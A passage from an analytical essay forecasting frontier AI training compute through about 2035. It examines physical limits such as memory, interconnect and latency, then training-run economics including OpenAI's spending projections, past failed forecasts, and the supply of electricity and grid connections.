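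Two other assumptions were also too pessimistic. The calculation treated memory traffic as proportional to compute, but larger matrices need less traffic per operation. Memory also improved faster than before. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip as about 22 terabytes a second, more than six times that of the H100.

The essay listed several ways the memory-limited scenario could fail. High-bandwidth memory allows wider connections to the processor, though in 2023 it cost up to $120 per gigabyte, against $3 for ordinary memory, and heat made it difficult to stack more than 12 layers. FlashAttention, which computes one part of a language model with fewer memory accesses, had tripled the training speed of GPT-2. Avoiding duplicate copies of data across chips had made another model train eight times faster. According to the essay,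 compute could grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by 2030 if such improvements eased the bottleneck by a factor of ten or more. So far, the frontier has been much closer to this faster growth than to the memory-limited scenario.

### Moving data between chips

Adding chips adds memory, but the chips also have to exchange results. When developers spread a model over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every byte it must send or receive. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled this for a three-month run on hardware like the H100 and found that utilisation begins to fall above about 1e28 FLOP, 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4, a run of that size would happen in mid-2027.

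Developers can delay the problem with faster connections. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that specialised links already available in 2024 would allow efficient runs of up to about 1e30 FLOP. Their model is optimistic in places, for example in leaving out the data movement of the attention mechanism, which a language model uses to relate words to one another, so real clusters may lose utilisation in smaller runs. Above 1e30 FLOP, the delay before each message arrives matters more than the amount of data in it.

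### The latency wall

Training has two kinds of steps that cannot run at the same time. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Training also proceeds in updates. In each update, the program processes a batch of tokens, works out how to change the parameters, and changes them before the next batch starts. This gives a minimum duration:

minimum training time = (tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × delay per layer

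More chips cannot shorten this time once each step takes as little time as the hardware allows. Larger batches can, because they reduce the number of updates, but only up to a point. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and more tokens make the estimate more precise. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, the progress made by one update is

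progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, an update makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger uses ten times as much compute but makes only 1.8 times as much progress.

Epoch AI estimated the delays from measurements on existing hardware. One matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the chip before the H100, and combining the results from eight chips in a server takes another 9.2 microseconds. Each layer needs four multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the delay is about 110 microseconds per layer.

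In its worked example, Epoch AI rounds this up to 120 microseconds and assumes nine months to train a model with 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, the model needs 1.4e16 tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, the developer must make 233 million updates in sequence, or about ten a second. At 120 microseconds per layer, that leaves time for roughly 850 layers. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run takes about 6e31 FLOP.

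A cluster of this size would also have to send messages between servers, which takes longer. Epoch AI estimates a delay of 400 microseconds per layer with 300 million H100s, which lowers the largest possible run to 7e30 FLOP. Its overall range for the latency wall is 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

The range depends on how the critical batch size grows. A better model makes smaller errors, so it takes more data to see how to improve it, and the useful batch grows. Epoch AI assumes that both batch size and the number of layers grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. A run with a hundred times the compute then has ten times as many parameters and tokens, 2.15 times as many layers and batches 2.15 times as large. The effects of the extra layers and larger batches on training time cancel out, so the minimum time grows tenfold, in proportion to the number of tokens. If batches could grow as fast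 as the dataset, the minimum time would grow only 2.15-fold.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found a similar absolute limit of about 1e31 FLOP for a three-month run. By the scaling just described, a run three times as long could be nine times as large, which would put their limit at about 9e31 FLOP for nine months, near the top of Epoch AI's range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Erdil worked at Epoch AI and the institute took its delay for the A100 from the same experiments.

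Developers could also raise the limit set by communication delays. Larger servers would reduce the number of slow messages between servers, and connecting all the servers directly would reduce the delay further but would require much more complicated wiring. Meta wrote its own communication software for Llama 3.1 and claims that it can save tens of microseconds. Models might also work with fewer layers. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance, but it is unclear whether a model trained with fewer layers from the start would do as well.

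Physical limits are unlikely to constrain training compute before 2030. If compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 3e30 FLOP around the end of 2030 and 1e32 FLOP in early 2033. At 3.6x a year, it will reach those levels in 2032 and 2035.

### Run length

Developers could fit larger runs within the latency wall by training for several years. The reasons against this are more economic than physical, because a developer who waits to start can use better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives the best run length for a developer with a fixed budget who wants a model ready by a deadline.

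Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g. A run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T then yields an amount of compute per dollar proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S). Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

best run length = T − S = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues used a growth rate of g = 0.281 a year for hardware, or a doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. Adding the rate at which training methods improve, 0.541 a year, shortens it to 1.2 years. If budgets also grow quickly and the developer has to buy all the chips at the start, it falls to 6.5 months. In a case they added in May 2026, the developer can add new chips during the run, and the best length is 10.2 months.

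A later study, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, compared this reasoning with 95 actual runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the time. But developers did not appear to make the trade-off that the model describes. Their chips were on average two and a half years old, and in almost every year developers who trained for longer did not have worse hardware. The model also does not account for a company using its chips for other work after the run ends, which makes it cheaper to buy many chips for a short run. In reply, Epoch AI said that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the disadvantages of releasing a model late, but that it still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold.

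Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives March 2029 as its central estimate of when training runs will reach one year on current trends. Its summary gives a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036, but its analysis gives February 2028 to November 2030. Only 19 models had usable data on duration, so the wider interval is safer. Epoch AI's other projection gives an earlier date, May 2027, mainly because it uses a limit of 8.6 months instead of a year. Runs may also take longer to reach a year, since Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that their length will grow by only 10–20% a year through 2030.

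Longer training runs can add little further growth in compute. GPT-4 probably trained for about 100 days. Extending such a run to a year would multiply its compute by less than four, which is less than one year of growth at the recent rate. Developers also cannot make up the shortfall for long by using a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used for frontier runs has grown by 2.4x a year, already slightly faster than the 2.3x for all Nvidia chips in use.

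### Three trajectories to 2035

A forecaster can check a long projection against these limits by working out what hardware it would require. Sharma projects training compute from a 3e26 FLOP run in 2026 out to 2035 at three growth rates. The "Current" trajectory grows by 3.51x a year, the trend through twelve well-known models since 2012. "Better" uses a published estimate of 4.2x for the deep-learning era, and "Optimistic" assumes 10x to test whether such growth is possible.

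A training run's compute is the energy it uses multiplied by its efficiency in FLOP per joule. Sharma assumes that chips in actual use achieve 1e12 FLOP per joule in 2026, so the first run consumes about 83 gigawatt-hours. The energy for a run might grow 100-fold to 1,000-fold by 2035, and any further growth in compute has to come from better efficiency.

| Trajectory | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | FLOP per joule needed if energy grows 1,000-fold | FLOP per joule needed if energy grows 100-fold |
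|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10^31.4 | 8e13 | 8e14 |
| Better | 10^32.1 | 4e14 | 4e15 |
| Optimistic | 10^35.5 | 1e18 | 1e19 |

Sharma presents the Optimistic trajectory as a stress test that ordinary room-temperature chips could not pass. By Forethought's conversion, it needs an efficiency within a factor of 3 to 30 of Landauer's bound. Sharma considers the other two trajectories feasible if efficiency improves substantially.

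That judgement looks generous compared with the CMOS limit, which Sharma does not use. With 1,000 times the energy, the Better trajectory needs an efficiency above the limit of 2.9e14 FLOP per joule that Ho and colleagues estimate for 16-bit numbers, so it would fit under their limit only with shorter number formats. The Current trajectory fits at 16 bits, but its efficiency would have to grow by about 1.6x a year, compared with a measured rate of 1.28x. At the measured rate, the 2035 run would need about 730 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 415 for all the world's data centres in 2024.

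Sharma's calculation also leaves out latency. The Current trajectory ends at 2.5e31 FLOP, inside Epoch AI's range for the latency wall, and the Better one ends slightly above it. The starting point is, if anything, too low, since Grok 4 was already estimated at 5e26 FLOP in 2025. Starting from Grok 4 would raise the end of the Current trajectory about sixfold, to 1.4e32 FLOP, above Epoch AI's range. By 2035, even the slowest of the three growth rates would probably require changes in how developers connect chips or train models, however much electricity they could buy.

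## Will anyone pay for ever larger training runs?

Physical limits allow much larger training runs until about 2030, so developers may run short of money first. How soon that happens depends on whether one counts the cost of the training run or the far higher cost of the cluster it runs on.

### Runs and clusters

Someone has to pay for a cluster before training starts. The price covers chips, servers, networking and sometimes the building. A run then uses up part of the chips' working life, and its amortised cost is the matching part of the price:

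cost of the run ≈ cost of the cluster × length of the run ÷ working life of the chips

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives three years as the conventional lifespan of an AI chip. Epoch AI's forecast of model counts starts from a $3 billion cluster. If that price is spread evenly over three years, a 100-day run costs about $270 million. The owner can use the chips for the remaining 2.7 years for experiments, other models or paying customers.

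Even the cost of a single past run is uncertain. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go. The hardware had cost as much as $35 million to buy, and the final run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public rental rates. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of the public rate, which makes about $3 million for the final run, or up to $10 million including the experiments leading up to it. Two budget forecasts can therefore start from costs that differ by a factor of ten.

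Developers pay for staff as well as compute. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted hardware, energy and research staff. Using their work, Epoch AI estimates that compute makes up about half the cost of developing a frontier model, and staff pay is the largest part of the rest.

According to Epoch AI, the hardware cost of a leading cluster has risen by 1.9x a year and the cost of training a frontier model by 2.5x. Longer runs can explain the difference, because they use up more of the chips' working lives. Run length has grown by about 1.4x a year, which, combined with the growth in hardware cost, would raise training costs by about 2.7x a year.

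If current trends continue, the clusters used for frontier training will cost over $100 billion by 2030 and could support runs of about 1e29 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*. The full report gives $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Reaching that figure would take slightly faster growth than the measured trend of 1.9x a year, which would turn the $3 billion cluster of early 2025 into one costing $74 billion in early 2030 and $141 billion by the end of that year. Epoch AI expects the amortised cost of a single model to be only "billions of dollars". That looks low, because by the formula above, a 184-day run on a $200 billion cluster, as in the institute's median scenario, would cost about $34 billion.

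The cluster is the harder purchase to justify because the buyer commits the money before knowing what the models will earn. But the buyer can recover it from more than one model. Large developers have used an estimated 60–80% of their compute for inference, much of it for customers. Whether anyone will pay for the next cluster therefore depends on what AI services earn as a whole.

### What OpenAI earns and plans to spend

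Epoch AI argued in 2025 that revenue could justify such clusters. The largest developers were already earning billions of dollars a year, and their revenue had been growing 2–3x a year. At 3x growth, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

OpenAI's latest figures roughly follow that trend. The company expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That implies about $35 billion for 2026, which matches an earlier company forecast cited in Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian summary of agency reports.

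OpenAI plans to spend far more than it earns. In February 2026, it told investors that its computing would cost about $600 billion, and in July it raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) compares that cost with a tenfold rise in revenue. If the rise starts from $35 billion, revenue would reach about $350 billion in 2030. After the tripling in 2027, revenue would have to grow by 1.5x a year, much more slowly than in the past.

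OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more in cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. If the $856 billion computing bill covers the same five years, investors and lenders would have to provide the equivalent of about a third of it. Customers would have to cover the rest, along with staff and all other expenses. Stan notes that the projected cash burn had improved even though the computing bill had grown by $256 billion, so OpenAI apparently expects to cover the whole increase with extra revenue or savings elsewhere.

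News from December 2026 is less encouraging. OpenAI will burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% above an earlier one, which must have been around $25 billion. Denar reports that OpenAI is also seeking less new money, with a target of $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The company would need about fourteen $20 billion rounds to raise $278 billion. At about the same time, The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

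These figures cover one company and come from investor presentations and unnamed sources, not audited accounts. OpenAI also relies on the capital of firms such as Crusoe that build data centres for it. Those firms, too, have to believe that OpenAI's revenue will keep growing.

### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that even investors who expect AI to be profitable may not spend fast enough to keep compute growing at its current pace.

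Edelman and Ho start from the uncertainty about returns. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, required nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a cluster a thousand times larger would probably cost at least a thousand times more. GATE, an economic model, estimates that the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, a result Edelman and Ho consider dubious. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to expand compute in steps of, say, 10x, and see what each generation of models earns before paying for the next.

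Each step also takes longer than the one before. A developer can rent a thousand chips within days, but hundreds of thousands need a new data centre, and beyond some point the world needs new chip factories. Edelman and Ho estimate the time from planning a model to releasing it at each scale:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
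| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

By one estimate based on these figures, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing by 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

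The delay reaches five years, even though $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, because the delays at each step accumulate. In a simple calculation at 2.2x a step, the increase takes 5.3 steps. Suppose the first step takes one year. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each takes about a third of a year longer than the one before. Together they take 9.3 years instead of 5.3, which moves the date from late 2030 to late 2034.

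The result depends heavily on the extra year added for each tenfold increase, and Epoch AI's article is inconsistent about that figure. The main text gives about a year, but the closing discussion gives eight months as the standard estimate and describes four months as plausible. The same calculation would put the trillion-dollar cluster in mid-2033 using eight months and in early 2032 using four.

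Edelman and Ho list other weaknesses in the estimate. Investors might not have to wait for a model's release if benchmarks became better at predicting what it will earn. Companies can also build faster, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. A government crash programme could shorten lead times further, developers can apply for permits before they have the funding, and robots or AI systems might one day speed up construction. There is little evidence on how much extra spending shortens lead times. But the estimate also leaves out some possible bottlenecks, such as training enough workers, which could make the slowdown worse.

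One of their example timelines already looks too slow. They expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after Meta planned it. Epoch AI's newer date is January 2028.

OpenAI's spending plan allows another rough check. The company was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025. If that grew 2.2x a year, it would total $1.2 trillion over the next five years. If the steps lengthened as in the calculation above, the total would be about $500 billion. The July presentation's figure of $856 billion is between the two, so OpenAI seems to expect some slowdown, though less than the lead-time model implies.

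All of this concerns a developer's total compute. Edelman and Ho thought that training compute might keep growing 5x a year for another year or two, because developers could give the largest run a bigger share of their chips. The trend would then last until about 2027.

### When budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, predicted in 2025 that growth in training compute would slow sharply after about 2029 unless AI earns enough to pay for the next cluster.

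Nesov compares successive generations of hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. By 2024, the largest clusters had around 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion. For 2026, he expected 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Abilene, at a cost of $22–28 billion. Over these four years, cluster speed grows about 3.55x a year. Epoch AI measures faster growth in training compute, at 5x a year, and longer runs account for most of the difference.

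The computing a dollar buys grows by only about 1.4x a year, so most of the growth in training compute has to come from spending. Between 2024 and 2026, the cost of the largest cluster rises by 2.35x a year. At that rate, it would reach about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 figure "borderline plausible" but thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become much more capable by then. If it has not, he expects the leading AI companies to earn on the order of $100 billion a year, which a technology company can earn from a mildly useful product that reaches everyone. AI that could replace a good part of human labour would have a market of tens of trillions of dollars.

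If spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips become cheaper. Nesov compares how long a 2,000-fold increase takes at each rate:

3.55^6 ≈ 2,000, while 1.4^22.6 ≈ 2,000

The increase that took six years, from 2022 to 2028, would then take until about 2050 to repeat.

This scenario differs from Epoch AI's mainly after 2030. Nesov estimates that a $140 billion cluster could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP in three and a half months. Two years of growth at 1.4x a year would bring that to 1e29 FLOP in 2030, the same as Epoch AI's projection.

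Critics pointed out that chip prices would fall if demand levelled off, because Nvidia could no longer charge such high margins. Nesov replied that the margins make up at most about 60% of a cluster's cost, so removing them would shorten the 22 years by less than three, and only once. Another objection was that spending would probably keep rising slowly. Nesov accepted this and looked at what happened after the dot-com bubble. The largest projects of that time cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies were each investing about $80 billion a year. With similar growth in AI, the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete around 2045. The slowdown could also be worse than he calculated, because chip sales pay for much of the research that improves chips. If sales stagnate, the 1.4x yearly improvement may fall as well.

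OpenAI's plans fit Nesov's argument fairly well. If OpenAI's revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027, a $140 billion cluster in 2028 would be expensive but possible, especially if several companies shared the cost. But a $770 billion cluster would cost almost as much as all the computing OpenAI plans to buy through 2030. For spending to stay on Nesov's trend until then, either OpenAI would have to raise its planned spending again or a richer company would have to build the cluster.

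In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how such a slowdown would affect AI capabilities. They reconstructed OpenAI's research and training compute for 2018–2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To project compute to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending forecast, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep growing at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Beyond 2030, they held growth at its 2029–2030 rate.

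They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers need compute for experiments to improve the algorithms. Slower compute growth therefore holds back both, which gives

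future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, the horizon also grows half as fast. On OpenAI's projected path, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow period.

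The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up algorithm research without needing more compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that each doubling of training compute will keep lengthening the horizon by the same proportion. Data from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families mostly fit this assumption, but with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

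The spending forecast is the most outdated part. Whitfill and colleagues used a September 2025 report with a headline figure of $350 billion for OpenAI's computing costs. The July 2026 figure is more than twice as high. The two totals may not cover the same costs or years, but OpenAI has clearly raised its planned spending, so the slowdown may come later than 2028 or be milder.

### Earlier predictions that the money would run out

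Since 2018, forecasters have been estimating when training runs would become unaffordable. Comparing their estimates with what has happened so far is a useful test of such arguments.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in May 2018 and usually cited as "AI and Compute", started the debate. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold since the 2012 image classifier AlexNet and was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. It accepted that cost would eventually limit this growth, but thought the trend could continue for several more years because the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

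Carey replied in July by calculating how long anyone could afford this trend. He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. With compute growing tenfold a year and hardware slowly getting cheaper, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of about $20 billion, so he took that as the most a company could spend on one experiment. He set the US government's limit at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project reached at its peak. Companies could then sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for five or six. If new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend might last ten years.

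The 2018 trend in training compute stopped almost at once. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. By July 2025, it would have required a run of about 3e31 FLOP, some 50,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

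Carey was not wrong, since he had presented his dates as upper limits and warned that the trend might end sooner. But his ceilings had little to do with why it ended. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5–12 million, a tiny fraction of what Google or Amazon could have spent. More likely, the trend ended because the cheap early growth had run out. AlexNet took less than a week to train on two graphics cards, and until 2014 most researchers used no more than eight chips, so they could multiply their compute many times before anyone had to approve a large budget. The next step on the trend would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than language models earned at the time.

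The trend was also a poor guide from the start. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* reports that OpenAI fitted it to only about 15 data points. The paper's own, much larger dataset gave a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012–2022, or growth of about 4.3x a year.

Lohn and Musser nevertheless used the 3.4-month doubling time in January 2022. They priced compute at Google's rental rates, about $450 for a day at 1e15 FLOP/s. At that price, the model that the trend predicted for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. The cost would have passed that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022, the annual cost of the Apollo programme, scaled to the modern economy, in October 2024, and US GDP in June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP in May 2027. They concluded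 that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already.

They were right about that trend, and some of their detailed estimates were good. They calculated that training a GPT-4 a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would take at least 3.9e25 FLOP (450,000 days at 1e15 FLOP/s) and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4 was trained with 2e25 FLOP.

Lohn and Musser's broader conclusion, that AI progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on large increases in compute, has held up badly. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described demand for the largest models as slowing, but developers kept increasing training compute by 4–5x a year. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they called "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". At the prices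 they used, such a run would take about 4e26 FLOP. xAI, a private company founded after their report appeared, has since trained Grok 4 with slightly more.

They erred partly because they tested only the fastest version of the trend. If compute grew by 4.3x a year at constant prices from their more realistic cost for GPT-3, $4.6 million in 2020, a single run would cost as much as US GDP in about 2031 instead of 2026. Their finding that growth of more than 10x a year was unaffordable was little evidence against growth of 4x. Similarly, if nobody builds Nesov's $770 billion cluster by 2030, spending could still grow at a slower rate.

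Lohn and Musser also judged affordability by comparing training runs with large government science projects. Within a few years, developers were earning billions of dollars from chatbots, and investors had a commercial reason to pay for larger models. By March 2024, the Washington think tank CNAS considered it possible for private companies to fund an increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, to about a million times GPT-4's level.

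A more cautious forecast has done well so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of final training runs grew by about 3.2x a year between 2009 and 2022. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, a version of the same study, forecast that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. The central estimate agrees with Epoch AI's later finding that amortised costs were reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. After 2025, the forecast has costs growing by only about 1.6x a year and reaching $233 billion around 2040, with an interval from 2033 to 2062. At that rate, the most expensive run of 2028 would cost about $1.5 billion, compared with about $6 billion at the 2.5x a year that Epoch AI has measured since.

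## Will there be enough electricity?

A developer who can pay for a larger cluster still has to find power for it. In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to limit the largest training run of 2030 before chip production did. Since then, estimates of the power such a run would need have changed little, but forecasts of the power data centres can get have changed a lot and now differ widely.

### How much power a 2030 run needs

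Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, the cluster needed 27 megawatts. If training compute kept growing by about 4x a year, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2e29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

The power would grow much less than that. At 1.28x a year, chips in 2030 would do about four times as many operations per joule. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the gain. Epoch AI also assumed that runs would lengthen by 20% a year, so a 2030 run would last three times as long as Llama's 72 days and spread its energy use over that time. Together, these changes divide the power by 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

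power in 2030 = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI's result is 6 GW. At the time, all US data centres together drew a little over 20 GW on average, and a large aluminium smelter draws about 1 GW.

Grok 4 provides a newer starting point. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, puts the peak power of xAI's first 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts. Training Grok 4 would have taken 102 days on those chips. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 400 times as large, so it would need about 60 GW with the same chips and duration. Dividing by 4 for better chips and by 2.1 for a run of 216 days gives about 7 GW. This estimate includes no further gain from 8-bit numbers, because Grok 4 probably used them already.

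The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time in the calculation from Llama 3.1.

| Assumption changed | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 GW |
| Chip efficiency grows 1.4x a year instead of 1.28x | 3.0 GW |
| Runs lengthen by 10% a year instead of 20% | 9.5 GW |
| Runs stay at 72 days | 17 GW |
| Compute grows 5x a year | 18 GW |

EPRI and Epoch AI revised the first estimate in 2025 by projecting growth rates:

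growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Epoch AI assumed that compute would grow by 4–5x a year, efficiency by 33–52% and run length by 10–20%. The middle of each range implies that power grows by about 2.7x a year. Measured growth since 2018 has been slower, at 2.2x a year, because run length used to increase faster, by 26–50% a year. Epoch AI settled on a range of 2.2x to 2.9x, which puts the largest runs of 2030 at 4–16 GW. Starting from a run of 130 MW in mid-2025, power would reach 4.5 GW by the start of 2030 at the lower rate and 16 GW at the higher one.

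Most of the gap between 4 and 16 GW depends on how developers respond when training runs stop getting longer. Adding chips faster to compensate would push power demand towards the top of the range, while accepting slower growth in compute would keep power demand near its past trend. The 2024 estimate of 6 GW, which implies growth of 2.4x a year, is well inside the newer range.

RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) projects that training could demand up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. That is growth of 2.8x a year, close to Epoch AI's upper rate. RAND assumes that training compute keeps growing as it has and that the whole run happens at one site. The difference between 6 and 8 GW is smaller than the effect of any single change in the table, so it gives little reason to prefer either estimate.

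These are all estimates of demand. Epoch AI cautions that it did not model the supply limits in detail and that so much growth may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end.

### Sites and grid connections

A cluster drawing 6 GW for 216 days would use about 31 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 3% of what the world's data centres may use in 2030. That much energy is available, but getting several gigawatts to one place by a given date is harder.

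Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1–5 GW of power by 2030, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. At the time, the nearly 300 data centres of Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, shared about 5 GW of peak capacity. The head of NextEra, a large US utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that one for 5 GW would be hard to find.

Developers have since begun building at the lower end of that range. A 1.2 GW data centre for OpenAI is under construction in Abilene, Texas, and Meta has planned more than 2 GW in Louisiana. Abilene's capacity is within the 1–2 GW that EPRI projects a frontier run will need in 2028. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report in *US Grid Constraints* that many leading developers plan sites above 5 GW in Texas, but that only a few of these projects look credible. The study comes from SemiAnalysis, a research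 firm that sells data on chips and data centres.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks the construction of 93 large AI data centres by satellite. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. The completed sites would average about 0.54 GW each, so a 6 GW training run would need about eleven average sites or one exceptionally large one.

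IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by data centres of all kinds will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the 2030 figure slightly, to 1,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, this corresponds to 120 GW of new capacity on top of today's 120 GW, with three quarters of the new capacity for AI. The energy and capacity figures are consistent, because 1,000 terawatt-hours a year is an average of 114 GW, or about half of the 240 GW total, and data centres typically draw about half of their rated capacity.

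In the highest case in the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, demand in 2035 was about 45% above the central projection. In its 2026 update, the agency considers a much faster rise before 2030 less likely because of shortages of equipment and grid connections. But those shortages also attract investment in new factories, and the IEA thinks demand after 2030 could rise even further than in its earlier cases.

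Grid connections are slow almost everywhere. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) cites an IEA count of more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large consumers waiting to connect. In the United States, Epoch AI found that new power plants had recently waited an average of five years, and that a transmission line typically takes about ten years to build. These queues overstate future demand because developers don't build everything they apply for. The data centres planned in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than those grids can currently supply at their peak, and the IEA expects that some will never be built.

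Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate how much spare capacity the US grid has left:

headroom = reliable supply − peak demand − required reserves

Reliable supply counts only what a plant can contribute when the grid is short of power. A new solar farm adds little in a region that already has many, because they all stop producing at sunset, often when supply is tightest. The study projects that US grids will gain only about 15 GW of reliable supply a year for all uses, rising to 20 GW or more by 2030. It forecasts 21 GW of new data centres in 2026. On this basis, headroom falls below zero in 2027.

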